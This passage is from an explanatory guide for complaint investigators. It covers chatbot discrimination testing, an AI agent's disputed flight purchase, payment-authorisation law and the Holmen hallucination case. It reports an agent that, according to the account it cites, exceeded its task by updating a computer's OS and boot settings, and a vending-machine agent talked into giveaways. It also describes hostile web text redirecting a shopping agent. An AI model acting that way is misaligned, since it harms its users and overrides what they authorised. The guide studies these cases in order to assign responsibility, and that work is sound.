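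Pocornie did win on one point. According to Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'*, the university took seven months to deal with her complaint, and the Institute ruled that this was discriminatory. The Institute treats careless handling of a discrimination complaint as a breach of equality law in itself. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) adds that the student ombudsman had declined to take her complaint and should have directed her to the right place. A letting agency that ignored the woman's emails could lose in the same way, even if its chatbot had treated her fairly.

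The Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had relied on Proctorio's information under the pressure of the pandemic, an excuse few deployers could use now.

The Institute cannot issue binding rulings or award damages. Even so, in *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised to Pocornie and promised to review its complaints procedures.

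### Testing a chatbot in pairs

An investigator can test a chatbot more cleanly than anyone could test Proctorio, because she can change a name and nothing else. The method comes from situation testing, in which two well-matched people apply for the same flat or job. *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018), a French paper, calls such tests the most effective way to prove discrimination against an individual, and often the only one, although French law has traditionally treated covert tests as unfair evidence. The paper also describes Themis, a program that automatically tests other software for discrimination.

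For the letting agency, the investigator puts together 20 ordinary enquiries, including the woman's own message, and chooses ten pairs of names, each with one Nigerian surname (group A) and one English surname (group B). The names in a pair should suggest people of the same sex and a similar age and social class, or the test may measure something other than ethnicity. Sending every enquiry with every pair of names gives 200 pairs of messages.

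She asks the agency to run the test on a copy of the chatbot with a fixed property list, so that no flat can be let between two messages. Each message starts a new chat, and the order within each pair is random. If the product takes the user's name from an account, she has to change it there too. Before the test, she decides to count a reply as bad if it offers no viewing when the list contains a suitable flat. Somebody who can't see the names then scores the replies.

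Suppose the results are:

| | Group B reply good | Group B reply bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A reply good** | 148 | 10 |
| **Group A reply bad** | 30 | 12 |

In 160 pairs, both people got the same result, so those pairs show no difference between the groups. In 30 of the other 40, only the person in group A got a bad result, and in the remaining 10, only the person in group B did. If the names made no difference, each of these 40 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the investigator would expect about 20 of each.

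McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split. It squares the difference between the two numbers and divides by their total:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

A value of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in every 1,000 such tests. (This is not the probability that the chatbot is fair.)

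The size of the difference also matters. Group A got a bad reply 42 times in 200 (21 per cent) and group B 22 times in 200 (11 per cent), a gap of ten percentage points with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16.

These calculations treat the 200 pairs as independent, but they are not fully independent because each enquiry and each name appears several times. The investigator should check whether the bad replies are spread across enquiries and names. If most of them involve a single surname, the problem may be specific to that name and not to Nigerian names generally.

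A stated trait needs more care than a name because it can justify a different answer. If one message includes "I use a wheelchair", the chatbot may sensibly leave out a fourth-floor flat in a building without a lift. The scoring rule has to distinguish a useful adjustment like this from a refusal.

A test that finds no significant difference may not rule out discrimination by the agency. If 12 pairs had gone badly only for group A and 8 only for group B, McNemar's test would give a statistic of 0.8 and a p-value of about 0.37, but group A's true disadvantage could still be as high as six percentage points. The test would also miss the rule about rental history, because both people in each pair would give the same history. To detect that kind of indirect discrimination, the investigator needs to compare how real applicants from different groups fared, but the agency may not have recorded anyone's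 ethnicity.

### From the system to one person

The 200 pairs are good evidence that the tested chatbot treats people with Nigerian surnames worse when they ask about flats. They don't show whether the cause is the model, the agency's system prompt or the software that searches the property list, and they don't prove that the woman's surname affected the reply she got.

About 22 of the 42 bad replies to group A would have happened anyway, judging by group B's rate. The names account for the other 20, or 48 per cent. If the woman had to prove her case on the balance of probabilities with this figure alone, she would narrowly fail.

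Where the burden of proof shifts, the test gives her facts that suggest discrimination, and the agency must then prove that her surname played no part in the reply. Pointing out that 48 per cent is less than half would not prove this, but a log could if it showed that the property database had returned an error when she wrote, or that the agency added the three flats half an hour later. If the log shows that the database returned three flats and the chatbot told her there were none, the agency will probably lose.

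The Institute approached the Dutch childcare benefits scandal similarly. After several dozen people complained that the tax authority had discriminated against them, the Institute demanded the authority's data and analysed it. It found that harsh enforcement had affected people of foreign origin more often, so it presumed discrimination. The authority could still try to prove in each case that it had not discriminated. The Institute has a legal power to demand information, but getting the data was difficult because the authority regarded its cooperation as voluntary and cited official secrecy.

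An equality body can send paired messages to a public chatbot on its own, but it needs the company's cooperation to keep the property list constant or restore an old version. The Council of Europe's non-binding *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) says governments should consider giving equality bodies and ombudsmen a right to test AI systems for discrimination. This goes further than the EU AI Act, which provides for technical testing only of high-risk systems.

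### Unequal treatment in published studies

Research on similar models can help a complainant establish a presumption, as the face detection research did for Pocornie. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored women higher than men with similar qualifications and scored black men lower. The researchers estimated that these scoring differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Differences that small could still affect thousands of applicants, but a test with 200 pairs would usually miss them.

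Whether a model shows bias can depend on the task. For *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues told models about the user's characteristics and gave them several tasks. The models' scores on a standard knowledge test hardly changed, but their advice on salary negotiations differed markedly. In one example, OpenAI's o3 advised a man to ask for $400,000 and a woman with the same background to ask for $280,000. A provider's good results on a general fairness test would therefore be poor evidence that a letting agency's chatbot doesn't discriminate.

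Providers have since replaced most of these models. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Exhibit Systematic Bias in Judging Users, Study Finds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a more recent study that covers ChatGPT and Gemini. According to the entry, the chatbots applied more rigid criteria than people do and showed stronger and more consistent demographic biases in decisions such as lending and hiring. An AI system wrote parts of the entry, so a complaint body should read the study itself before relying on these findings.

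No human rights commission appears to have decided a discrimination complaint about a general-purpose model yet. Besides the Dutch cases, the nearest precedent is a ruling by France's equality body that Facebook's job-advertising algorithm discriminated indirectly by sex. Kumararajah, in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*, describes this as the first finding to treat bias in code as a breach of equality law. The Breeze ruling came earlier but left open whether the discrimination was unlawful.

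### Reversing the burden from the start

Some people want to spare complainants the first stage. One submission to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in April 2026 called for a "reverse burden of proof" to help victims of algorithmic discrimination. Under a full reversal, the woman would only have to show that the agency had used an AI system and that she had received a bad result. The agency would then have to prove that the system had not discriminated. Parliament could apply the same rule to other complaints about AI, so that the provider would have to disprove the warfarin patient's claim.

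The main argument for reversing the burden of proof is that complainants can't inspect these systems. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that someone alleging indirect discrimination must show that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately affects a protected group, which is difficult when the system is opaque. The agency can run 200 paired tests much more easily than a person looking for a flat. If every complaint required the agency to prove that it had not discriminated, it would have a strong reason to run the tests before launch and keep the results.

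In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) challenge the assumption that algorithms make discrimination harder to prove. They argue that a human decision-maker's reasons are obscure, whereas an algorithm's outputs can be reproduced and its biases measured under controlled conditions. This is only partly true of chatbots, because their replies vary and providers often change the chatbots themselves. But an investigator can still ask a chatbot the same question 400 times, which would not get natural answers from a human letting agent.

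A full reversal could also be unfair to respondents. In the worked example, 11 per cent of people with English surnames also got a bad reply. Any of them could complain of discrimination, and the agency would have to prove why a partly random process had produced a particular sentence. A company with good logs might manage this in some cases, but a small agency that rents its chatbot often could not. The Institute's evaluation warns against stretching the present rule so far that a person's feeling of being discriminated against counts as a fact, because not every unpleasant experience is discrimination.

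The Institute also thinks the law leaves little room for a different rule, since the current one comes from EU directives. That seems too cautious, because the directive on racial equality expressly allows countries to adopt rules of evidence that are more favourable to claimants.

The case for reversing the burden of proof is weaker outside equality law, which shares the burden because a decision-maker's reasons are hidden from the complainant. In the warfarin case, the man knows better than the provider what he read and when he took the tablets, and the provider would struggle to disprove his account. Presumptions that depend on a proven fault, like those in the EU's product liability directive, address the provider's advantage in evidence without making it liable for every injury that follows a chat.

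A better reform for discrimination complaints would make the first stage easier to pass. The complaint body could run the paired test itself, so that the complainant would need only her own record of the exchange. The burden of proof could also shift to the company automatically if it failed to keep its logs for a set period or refused to let the body test its system.

Reversing the burden of proof would not have helped Pocornie, because the university already had to prove that it had not discriminated, and it persuaded the Institute that it hadn't. She might have had a better chance if the Institute had required an independent test of the software on dark-skinned students before accepting the university's explanation.

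## Investigating what an AI agent did

When a chatbot gives bad advice, an investigator has to work out whether the person followed it. An AI agent can cause the loss itself by paying for something, sending an email or deleting a file. The agent's action is usually easy to prove. If it booked a flight, for example, the airline has a record of the booking and the bank has a record of the payment. The argument is about whether the user authorised the action, and no single company has all the records needed to settle that.

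Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy her a refundable return flight for under £300, and it buys a non-refundable one for £420. When she complains, the agent's provider blames the booking site, the booking site says it sold what the agent ordered, and her bank says she authorised the payment.

Complaints like hers will probably become more common. Fortune (2026) reported in April that few people were using agents to buy things. By July, according to Visa, agents were making live purchases in Europe from sellers such as the travel site lastminute.com. FStech's *Visa partners with European banks and merchants for agentic commerce launch* reports that more than 30 European card issuers had completed such purchases, including Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest.

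### Rebuilding the purchase

The investigator starts by putting every company's records into one timeline, with all times in UTC.

| Time on 3 September | What happened | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 18:40 | She linked her credit card to the agent and set a limit of £500 per purchase | Permission settings |
| 19:02 | She asked for a refundable return to Oslo for under £300 | Instruction |
| 19:03 | The booking site displayed a "Flex" fare at £284 | Saved copy of the page |
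| 19:03 | The model wrote that the Flex fare "fits the request" | Reasoning trace |
| 19:04 | The agent put the fare in the basket and clicked through three more pages | Tool calls |
| 19:05 | The basket total reached £420 | Saved copy of the page |
| 19:05 | The agent's app logged "confirmation: completed" | Confirmation screen |
| 19:06 | The booking site accepted an order for a non-refundable ticket | Merchant's order record |
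| 19:06 | The bank approved a payment of £420 | Payment record |

The price rose by £136 between 19:03 and 19:05. The tool calls should show whether the agent added a bag and a seat or the site added its own charges. The investigator also needs the fare rules for "Flex", because an airline may use the word for tickets that are changeable but not refundable. The line in the reasoning trace suggests that the model took "Flex" to mean "refundable", but its input may never have included the fare rules.

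In the log entry for the confirmation screen, "Completed" might mean that the piano tuner pressed a button, or that the app skipped the question because the price was below her £500 limit. The investigator should ask the provider what the label means and request an image of the screen as it appeared on the piano tuner's phone that evening.

Companies' clocks can differ by a few seconds, and a bank statement may give only the date the money left the account. It is safer to link records by order number and payment reference, and to use times only to establish the sequence of events within one company's log.

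### Which company holds which record

Investigators need records of the tools an agent used as well as the text it processed. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording each tool's version, how the agent got access to it, the tool's state before, during and after the task, and any errors.

All of these could matter to the Oslo ticket. If the provider updated its browser tool that morning, the agent might have clicked the wrong box on a page it had handled correctly the day before. If the agent signed in to the piano tuner's own booking account, a saved preference might have added the bag. The basket might already have contained something from an earlier visit. An error message might show that the £284 fare sold out while the agent was booking and the site replaced it with a more expensive one.

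| Holder | Records that the others are unlikely to have |
|---|---|
| Agent's provider | The text the model processed, the reasoning trace, the tool calls and the confirmation screen |
| Booking site | The fares on sale at that minute, the rules attached to the order, and changes to its pages |
| Bank | How it authenticated the payment, and what the payment request revealed about the agent |
| User | Settings and saved logins on her own device, and permissions she gave in other accounts |

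Who holds the evidence depends partly on where the agent ran. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's Operator used its own browser instead of the user's, so OpenAI could obtain more of the record. If an agent works in the user's browser, some evidence may exist only on her laptop. Even a full set of browser snapshots may not show what she or the agent agreed to in an earlier session.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this kind of fragmented responsibility the "many hands problem". When someone complains, each company can blame a step that it can't see. The investigator should therefore send preservation requests to all of the companies on the same day, even if her powers extend only to the bank. The record of an order may outlast the logs that explain it. TinyFish, a software vendor, reports that Visa's rules require order confirmations to stay on file for 120 days, whereas some agent logs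 may last only 30.

If two companies' records differ, the investigator should ask how each company made its record. A page that the agent's software saved at 19:03 is better evidence of what the agent received than a page the booking site recreates from its current template.

### Four possible findings

The same purchase can have four quite different explanations, and each points to a different person or company.

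If the saved basket page plainly read "£420, non-refundable" and the piano tuner's request was still in the text the model processed, the agent overlooked both of her conditions, and its provider should answer for that. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, takes a similar view. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), says businesses are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. In one of its examples, a service uses an agent to find deals, and the results should match what the customer asked for. The guidance doesn't decide individual claims, but a complaint body could treat it as evidence of good practice.

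The provider might reply that she allowed purchases of up to £500. That is a weak defence, because a spending limit protects her if something goes badly wrong and doesn't replace what she asked for on a particular evening. If the investigator wants to know how often the agent makes this mistake, the provider can replay the task on a copy of the booking site, since a replay on the live site might buy another ticket.

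Now suppose the page offered a "refundable" fare for £284, but the site added £136 in unavoidable charges and showed a no-refunds rule only after payment. The seller is then mainly responsible. According to the CMA, advertised prices should include all unavoidable charges. The site could hardly defend itself by saying that only software read the page, because the page would have misled a human assistant in the same way. The investigator can test this by showing the saved page to a few people. If they all find the refund rule and the agent missed it, the agent is probably at fault.

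In that case, the piano tuner may be able to recover the money from her card company. When a British customer uses a credit card to buy something costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act generally makes the card company jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract. If the card company refuses, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

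If she approved the final screen, responsibility depends on what it showed. If "£420, non-refundable" appeared in large type above the button, she would bear most of the responsibility, although the agent should not have proposed that ticket. If the screen showed only "Oslo trip ready to book", her approval would prove very little. Her approval would also mean little if the agent had already asked her to approve fourteen trivial steps. *Agentic AI and consumers*, a 2026 research paper from the CMA, warns that people who delegate tasks may defer too readily to automated decisions and become less able to scrutinise them. An investigator should check how many approvals the agent requested that evening and how long each screen was open before she approved it.

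The last possibility is that hostile text on a web page redirected the agent. The saved page would contain a passage written for software rather than shoppers, and the agent's actions would change soon after it processed that passage. Whoever wrote the text is most to blame, but the investigator will seldom find them. The booking site may share responsibility if it knew about the text and left it up, but less so if a stranger had only just posted it in a review. The provider would have to explain its defences. A simple check outside the model, comparing the basket total with £300, would have stopped this purchase regardless of the text on the page, so the provider will often be the right company to answer the complaint.

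The investigator should read the saved page as plain text and keep it out of any AI tool she uses, because the hostile passage might redirect that tool too.

### Whether the user authorised the payment

The piano tuner and her bank can both make a reasonable case from the same timeline. She consented to a refundable ticket for under £300. The bank received a valid request from an agent she had linked to her card, and the amount was below her £500 limit.

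Ashurst explains that under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. Britain's rules come from the same directive. Regulation 75 would require the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment properly, but this wouldn't settle what she had consented to. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the example of a user who grants an agent a budget of £100 a month. The user has not specifically authorised any one payment, so it is unclear which payments count as unauthorised. Another Pinsent Masons article quotes the view that somebody must work out whether the agent exceeded its authority before deciding who is liable.

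The law already has rules for human agents. If a company gives its buyer a company card and doesn't tell sellers about his £300 limit, a seller can often hold the company to a £420 purchase because the buyer appeared to have authority. The company can then claim against the buyer for ignoring his instructions. Under the same rules, an honest booking site could keep the Oslo ticket sale, and the piano tuner would have a claim against the agent's provider, since nobody can sue the software.

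Courts may not follow that analogy. *The Next AI Frontier* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) reported in October that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. *Moffatt*, the Air Canada case, is only a partial guide because the chatbot belonged to the seller and the customer made the purchase himself.

The American law firm Goodwin is more confident about disputes between users and banks, which its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls largely settled. In Goodwin's view, a user who gives an agent her credentials is responsible for what follows, unless she had told the bank that she was withdrawing permission or the bank breached its own security procedures. Goodwin considers disputes between users and agent platforms the real risk. FBT Gibbons, another American firm, describes a consumer whose agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price.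 Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, the payment may well count as authorised because the consumer gave the agent access. The consumer could then lose the rule's protection against unauthorised transfers.

A complaint body can reach a fair result by asking what each company knew. The provider had the piano tuner's full instruction, so in her complaint against the provider, that instruction should decide what she authorised. The bank knew only about the card and the £500 limit, so holding it to a £300 limit it was never told about would be harsh. If hostile text redirected the agent, she has a better argument that she never consented, because the purchase followed a stranger's instructions, but the bank would still say that it could not have known.

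If the agent instead pays directly from a bank account, the company that initiates the payment for the customer normally needs the Financial Conduct Authority's permission in Britain, as a budgeting app does. The ombudsman could therefore consider a complaint against that company as well as the bank. Addleshaw Goddard expects these companies to remain responsible for what their AI systems do.

British payment rules may change. Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the Financial Conduct Authority would consider whether agent payments need new regulation. In July, HM Treasury acknowledged that the rules predate modern AI and asked whether their provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). The government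 also has a commercial reason to act. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* notes that the government's AI plan for financial services describes uncertainty over liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption.

### What the card networks' rules add

Card networks have written rules faster than legislators have. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. FBT Gibbons says Visa's rulebook expressly covers agent purchases and requires identity checks and a token that stands in for the card number. FBT Gibbons also found that Mastercard's public rules didn't mention agents, although Mastercard had products for them.

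Reports conflict on what Visa's rules mean for customers. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* reports that the October 2026 edition makes the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider. TinyFish quotes the rule as making them responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". But Evidora (2026) reports that Visa has confirmed its zero-liability guarantee for agent purchases, so cardholders don't pay for unauthorised charges. Both could be true if the guarantee covers only purchases that the user never delegated, but then it wouldn't protect the piano tuner. All three companies sell services related to online commerce, so an investigator should ask the bank for the text of the rule in force on 3 September. A card network's rules can't remove rights that British law gives a bank's customer.

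She could still ask her bank to try a chargeback, in which the bank reclaims the money from the seller's side under the card network's rules. Chargeflow says disputed agent purchases follow the ordinary rules for online card payments, under which the seller usually bears the loss unless it wins the dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the seller then has to prove that the cardholder authorised a purchase they didn't make personally. TinyFish found no dispute code for agent purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, and no place in the dispute file to record what the user had asked the agent to do.

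American Express has promised more in *The next generation of commerce*, which describes future protection against purchases that depart from what the customer approved. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated request, and the customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. Claims may fail if the request was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". The conditions for the Oslo ticket, "refundable" and "under £300", are easy to check, so it is the kind of mistake the scheme is meant to cover. But the scheme is limited to certain American credit cards, so it is unlikely to help the piano tuner, who lives in Sheffield.

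Some new payment systems would create better evidence. According to FBT Gibbons, Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses one signed record of what the user wants and another of what is in the basket. AlgeriaTech reports that Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, which links the user's identity, instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record. If the signed request was for "refundable, under £300" and the signed basket contained "non-refundable, £420", the investigator could quickly see the mismatch, but she would still need the other logs to find out why it happened. She should also compare the signed request with the piano tuner's own words, because software may have changed "refundable" to "flexible" before the tuner signed it.

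None of this helps if the agent used a payment method with no dispute process. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that has no chargebacks. It lets agents pay instantly in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. An investigator should therefore find out how the agent paid before telling anyone to wait for the bank.

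### Two agents that caused losses

Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which an agent with remote access to a computer made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. The computer belonged to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. By his account, he had asked the agent only to find the machine on his network and connect to it. After connecting, the agent also updated the operating system and edited the start-up settings.

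The agent's record of its commands showed what had broken the computer, and Shlegeris's request showed that he hadn't asked for the changes. It is much less clear why the agent carried on after finishing the task. Responsibility would also be hard to assign in a complaint, because Shlegeris had set up the agent himself on top of a commercial model and given it enough access to do the damage.

The other loss occurred in an experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues. Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office, where Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version, with a second agent acting as "CEO", did much better there. When the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

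The sales and stock records are enough to establish a loss like this, but the total doesn't show how much of it came from the agent's own bad pricing and how much from people talking it into giveaways. An investigator would have to read the messages sent before each price change to separate the two, just as they would need the piano tuner's approval screen to separate the tuner's mistake from the agent's.

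## Choosing a remedy and acting on repeated complaints

An investigator who upholds a complaint must then decide what the company should do. A refund would settle the complaint about the Lisbon booking, but few complaint bodies can order a company to change what its chatbot tells other people.

### What each remedy is for

| Remedy | When it fits | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The complainant can't tell what went wrong | An ombudsman, for companies in its scheme |
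| Apology | The company treated someone badly, whether or not they lost money | An ombudsman; some equality bodies can only recommend one |
| Refund | The customer paid for something they didn't ask for or didn't get | An ombudsman, consumer tribunal or court |
| Compensation for loss | The fault cost more than the price, such as lost wages | An ombudsman, consumer tribunal or court |
| Compensation for distress | The fault caused serious upset or a lot of trouble | An ombudsman; a court for some wrongs, including discrimination and misuse of data |
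| Correction or deletion of data | A record about the person is false, or the company has no right to keep it | A data protection authority or court |
| Account changes | A setting, memory entry or suspension causes the problem | An ombudsman, for companies in its scheme |
| Change to the product | The fault is likely to affect other people | A regulator or court |

The Financial Ombudsman Service has most of these powers over banks and insurers. Under the FCA's rules, it can award money for financial loss, pain and suffering, damage to reputation, or distress, even where a court would award nothing. Its *Compensation for distress or inconvenience* gives two examples of directions that don't involve money: correcting a credit file and reinstating a no-claims discount.

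These directions help one customer at a time. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6148186*, a decision about Cynergy Bank, an ombudsman wrote that the service "can't ask businesses to change their processes". The ombudsman could consider only how the process had affected the two customers, and awarded them £50 after the bank had offered £30. So the nurse in Cardiff could recover her lost interest, but an ombudsman couldn't make her bank rewrite its chatbot's instructions.

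An explanation should describe what happened in the particular case. The provider could tell the man on warfarin that the model's input mentioned his medication and that an experimental system prompt discouraged warnings. A general reminder that AI can make mistakes would not explain what happened to him. If nobody has established the cause, the provider should say so rather than guess.

Apologies have a similar weakness. If the letting agency says it is sorry that the woman *felt* unfairly treated, it is apologising for her feelings. She would get more from an apology that accepts a specific finding, for example that the chatbot told her there were no flats when there were three.

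A refund doesn't help someone who was harmed by a free product, and a month's subscription fee is little compensation for a stomach bleed. Account changes take little effort, but they are easy to overlook as a remedy. For example, the provider could lower the piano tuner's spending limit and make the agent show her the final price before every purchase.

### Putting a price on distress

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Understanding compensation for distress or inconvenience* sets out these bands:

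| Award | Typical impact |
|---|---|
| An apology, or less than £100 | A one-off mistake with little effect that the firm put right quickly |
| £100 to £300 | Repeated small errors, or a larger one that takes reasonable effort to sort out, with effects lasting days or weeks |
| Over £300, up to about £750 | Considerable distress or significant disruption, typically over many weeks or months |
| Over £750, up to about £1,500 | Substantial distress or potentially serious humiliation, often felt over many months |
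| Over £1,500, up to about £5,000 | Sustained distress or severe disruption, typically for more than a year; the higher end can include personal injury |
| Over £5,000 | The most extreme cases |

Suppose the nurse's brother had offered to lend her the money for the roof. If the chatbot had answered correctly, she would have left her savings alone, so the bank should return the £420. She also spent three weeks phoning the bank and had to put off the roofer. That fits the second band, so an award of £200 would be reasonable. If the bank had insisted for four months that she had misread the reply, while rain came through the ceiling, she could expect an award in the third band.

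If she would have withdrawn the money anyway, the wrong answer did not cause the £420 loss. She could still receive compensation for the unwelcome surprise and her wasted time. The amount should be the same whether a person or a model gave her the wrong answer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5940602*, a customer said that Halifax's chat service had given him incorrect information, and the bank offered him £50 for distress and inconvenience.

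The service doesn't normally compensate people who complain on someone else's behalf, and it can't compensate executors personally. A scheme for AI complaints that copied these rules would give a bereaved family nothing for their own grief.

It also awards little for worry about something that might have happened but didn't. In one of its examples, a bank sends a customer's statement to a neighbour, who hands it over unopened. In another, a customer's father opens the statement and tells the family about his son's finances, which starts an argument. The bank made the same mistake both times, but the second customer would probably get more. On this approach, someone who discovers a chatbot's false claim about them before anyone else sees it would get a small award, however frightening the claim was.

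### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and number of sons. When he complained, OpenAI sent a reply that noyb (2025), the privacy group representing him, called a "template-answer".

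noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, citing the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) so that it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

A language model has no entry for a false conviction that the company could find, correct and check again, as it could in a database. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, explains that a hallucination is new information, not a copy of an error in the training data. Quite possibly no document anywhere contained the claim that Holmen had killed his sons. An authority that wants OpenAI to put this right has to choose between three actions.

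*Deleting data* means removing it from a training dataset, a stored chat or a memory. Deleting every page about Holmen from OpenAI's training data would not change the existing model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) adds that even a new model trained without particular data may produce outputs that resemble it. A model with less information about Holmen could also invent something else.

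*Changing the model* means altering the numbers that produce its replies. The company can fine-tune it, retrain it from scratch on revised data, or use "machine unlearning", which covers methods for removing the influence of particular training data more cheaply than retraining. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts widely regard full retraining as the method that best complies with the GDPR, but disagree about whether one person can demand it. Unlearning can make the rest of the model worse. It can also create a new privacy risk, because someone who compares the model before and after may be able to recover the removed data.

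*Filtering the output* means stopping a reply before the user sees it. This is quick but doesn't change the model. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, in which OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. noyb argues that hiding false data isn't enough because the GDPR also covers data a company keeps to itself.

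Companies may call any of these "unlearning". *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that this blurs an important difference between a model equivalent to one retrained without the data and a model that only avoids certain replies. An order to OpenAI should therefore specify what the company must do.

*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), from France's data protection authority, CNIL, weighs the harm to the person against the cost of fixing the model, and gives false accusations of criminal conduct as an example of serious harm. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL expects robust filters, preferably based on general rules rather than lists of names. That preference makes sense because a filter on Holmen's name would also stop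 ChatGPT from discussing anyone else with that name, and might miss a question about "the Trondheim father whose sons were found in a pond".

A good filter with regular checks would probably help Holmen more than retraining, which would cost far more and couldn't guarantee that the story never returned. noyb has the stronger argument when a model has memorised a real document, such as a medical record, because a filter leaves the private data in the model.

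### Where the complaint stands, and how to check a fix

noyb had tried to keep the case in Norway. It argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was mainly a sales operation and accused the Irish regulator of "protection by inaction". The case went to Ireland anyway. noyb's case page records the Irish Data Protection Commission as lead authority from June 2025, and listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it. The Commission may also have to decide whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data at all. Jansen's article suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented the murders as fact, which should help Holmen.

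OpenAI told the BBC that the reply came from an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people. But search only adds accurate pages to the text the model processes, and without them the same model might still invent a crime.

The Commission could check a fix by putting Holmen's question to each model OpenAI offers about 300 times, with and without web search. It should also try misspellings of his name, questions in Norwegian, and questions that describe the supposed crime without naming him. The Commission would have to repeat the test when OpenAI released a new model, and keep the results confidential because they might contain further accusations.

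This would check a filter or a change to the model, but to verify a deletion, the Commission would have to inspect the dataset or the chat records. Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify that an approximate unlearning method has worked. They also warn about "models in the dark", which other companies have built from an earlier model without the person's knowledge. If Holmen's story had come from an open-weight model, a corrected release would not fix the copies people had already downloaded.

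### How seven complaints become a systemic issue

A complaint body is more likely to notice a systemic issue if it records the same details for every complaint. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a report form with fields for the model's name, version and release date, how it was set up, and which tools it was connected to. An investigator should also record the date of the chat and the exact words of the disputed reply.

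If several complaints involve the same model version, that suggests a fault in training or in an update. Wording that recurs across the replies may come from a system prompt, but models also repeat stock phrases, so the investigator should check how often the wording appears in harmless replies. If the chats took place on the same date, that date may match an entry in the provider's change log. The date of the chat matters more than the date of the complaint, because people can complain days or months later.

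Suppose a body normally gets two complaints a month about missing medicine warnings from one chatbot, and in July it gets seven, including the one from the man on warfarin. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* in a month as e⁻² × 2ᵏ / *k*!. The chances of zero to six complaints add up to 99.5 per cent, so seven or more would arise by chance in about 0.5 per cent of months, or roughly once in 18 years.

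But a body that tracks 50 categories of complaint, each averaging two a month, should expect nearly three such false alarms a year. It can allow for this by dividing the risk it will accept among the categories. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month below 5 per cent, it would allow each category a 0.1 per cent chance, which raises the threshold for an alert to nine complaints. The July cluster would fall short of that threshold. The investigator could still look into it because six of the seven chats took place between 2 and 16 June, when the provider was testing the system prompt that discouraged warnings.

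Checking the figures after every new complaint creates a similar problem, since each check is another chance of a false alarm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes sequential tests, which limit the overall risk of a false alarm however often the figures are checked. When tested on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the method needed only a fraction of the original data to identify the groups already known to suffer more harm.

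### When publicity produces the same rise

Complaints can rise even when a chatbot is no more dangerous than before. Suppose 100 people a month get a harmful reply and 2 per cent of them complain. If a newspaper story about chatbots and medicines raises that share to 7 per cent, the body receives seven complaints a month instead of two.

Complaints can also rise because they have become easier to write. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reported that Ireland's data protection regulator was receiving far more complaints as people used AI to compile them.

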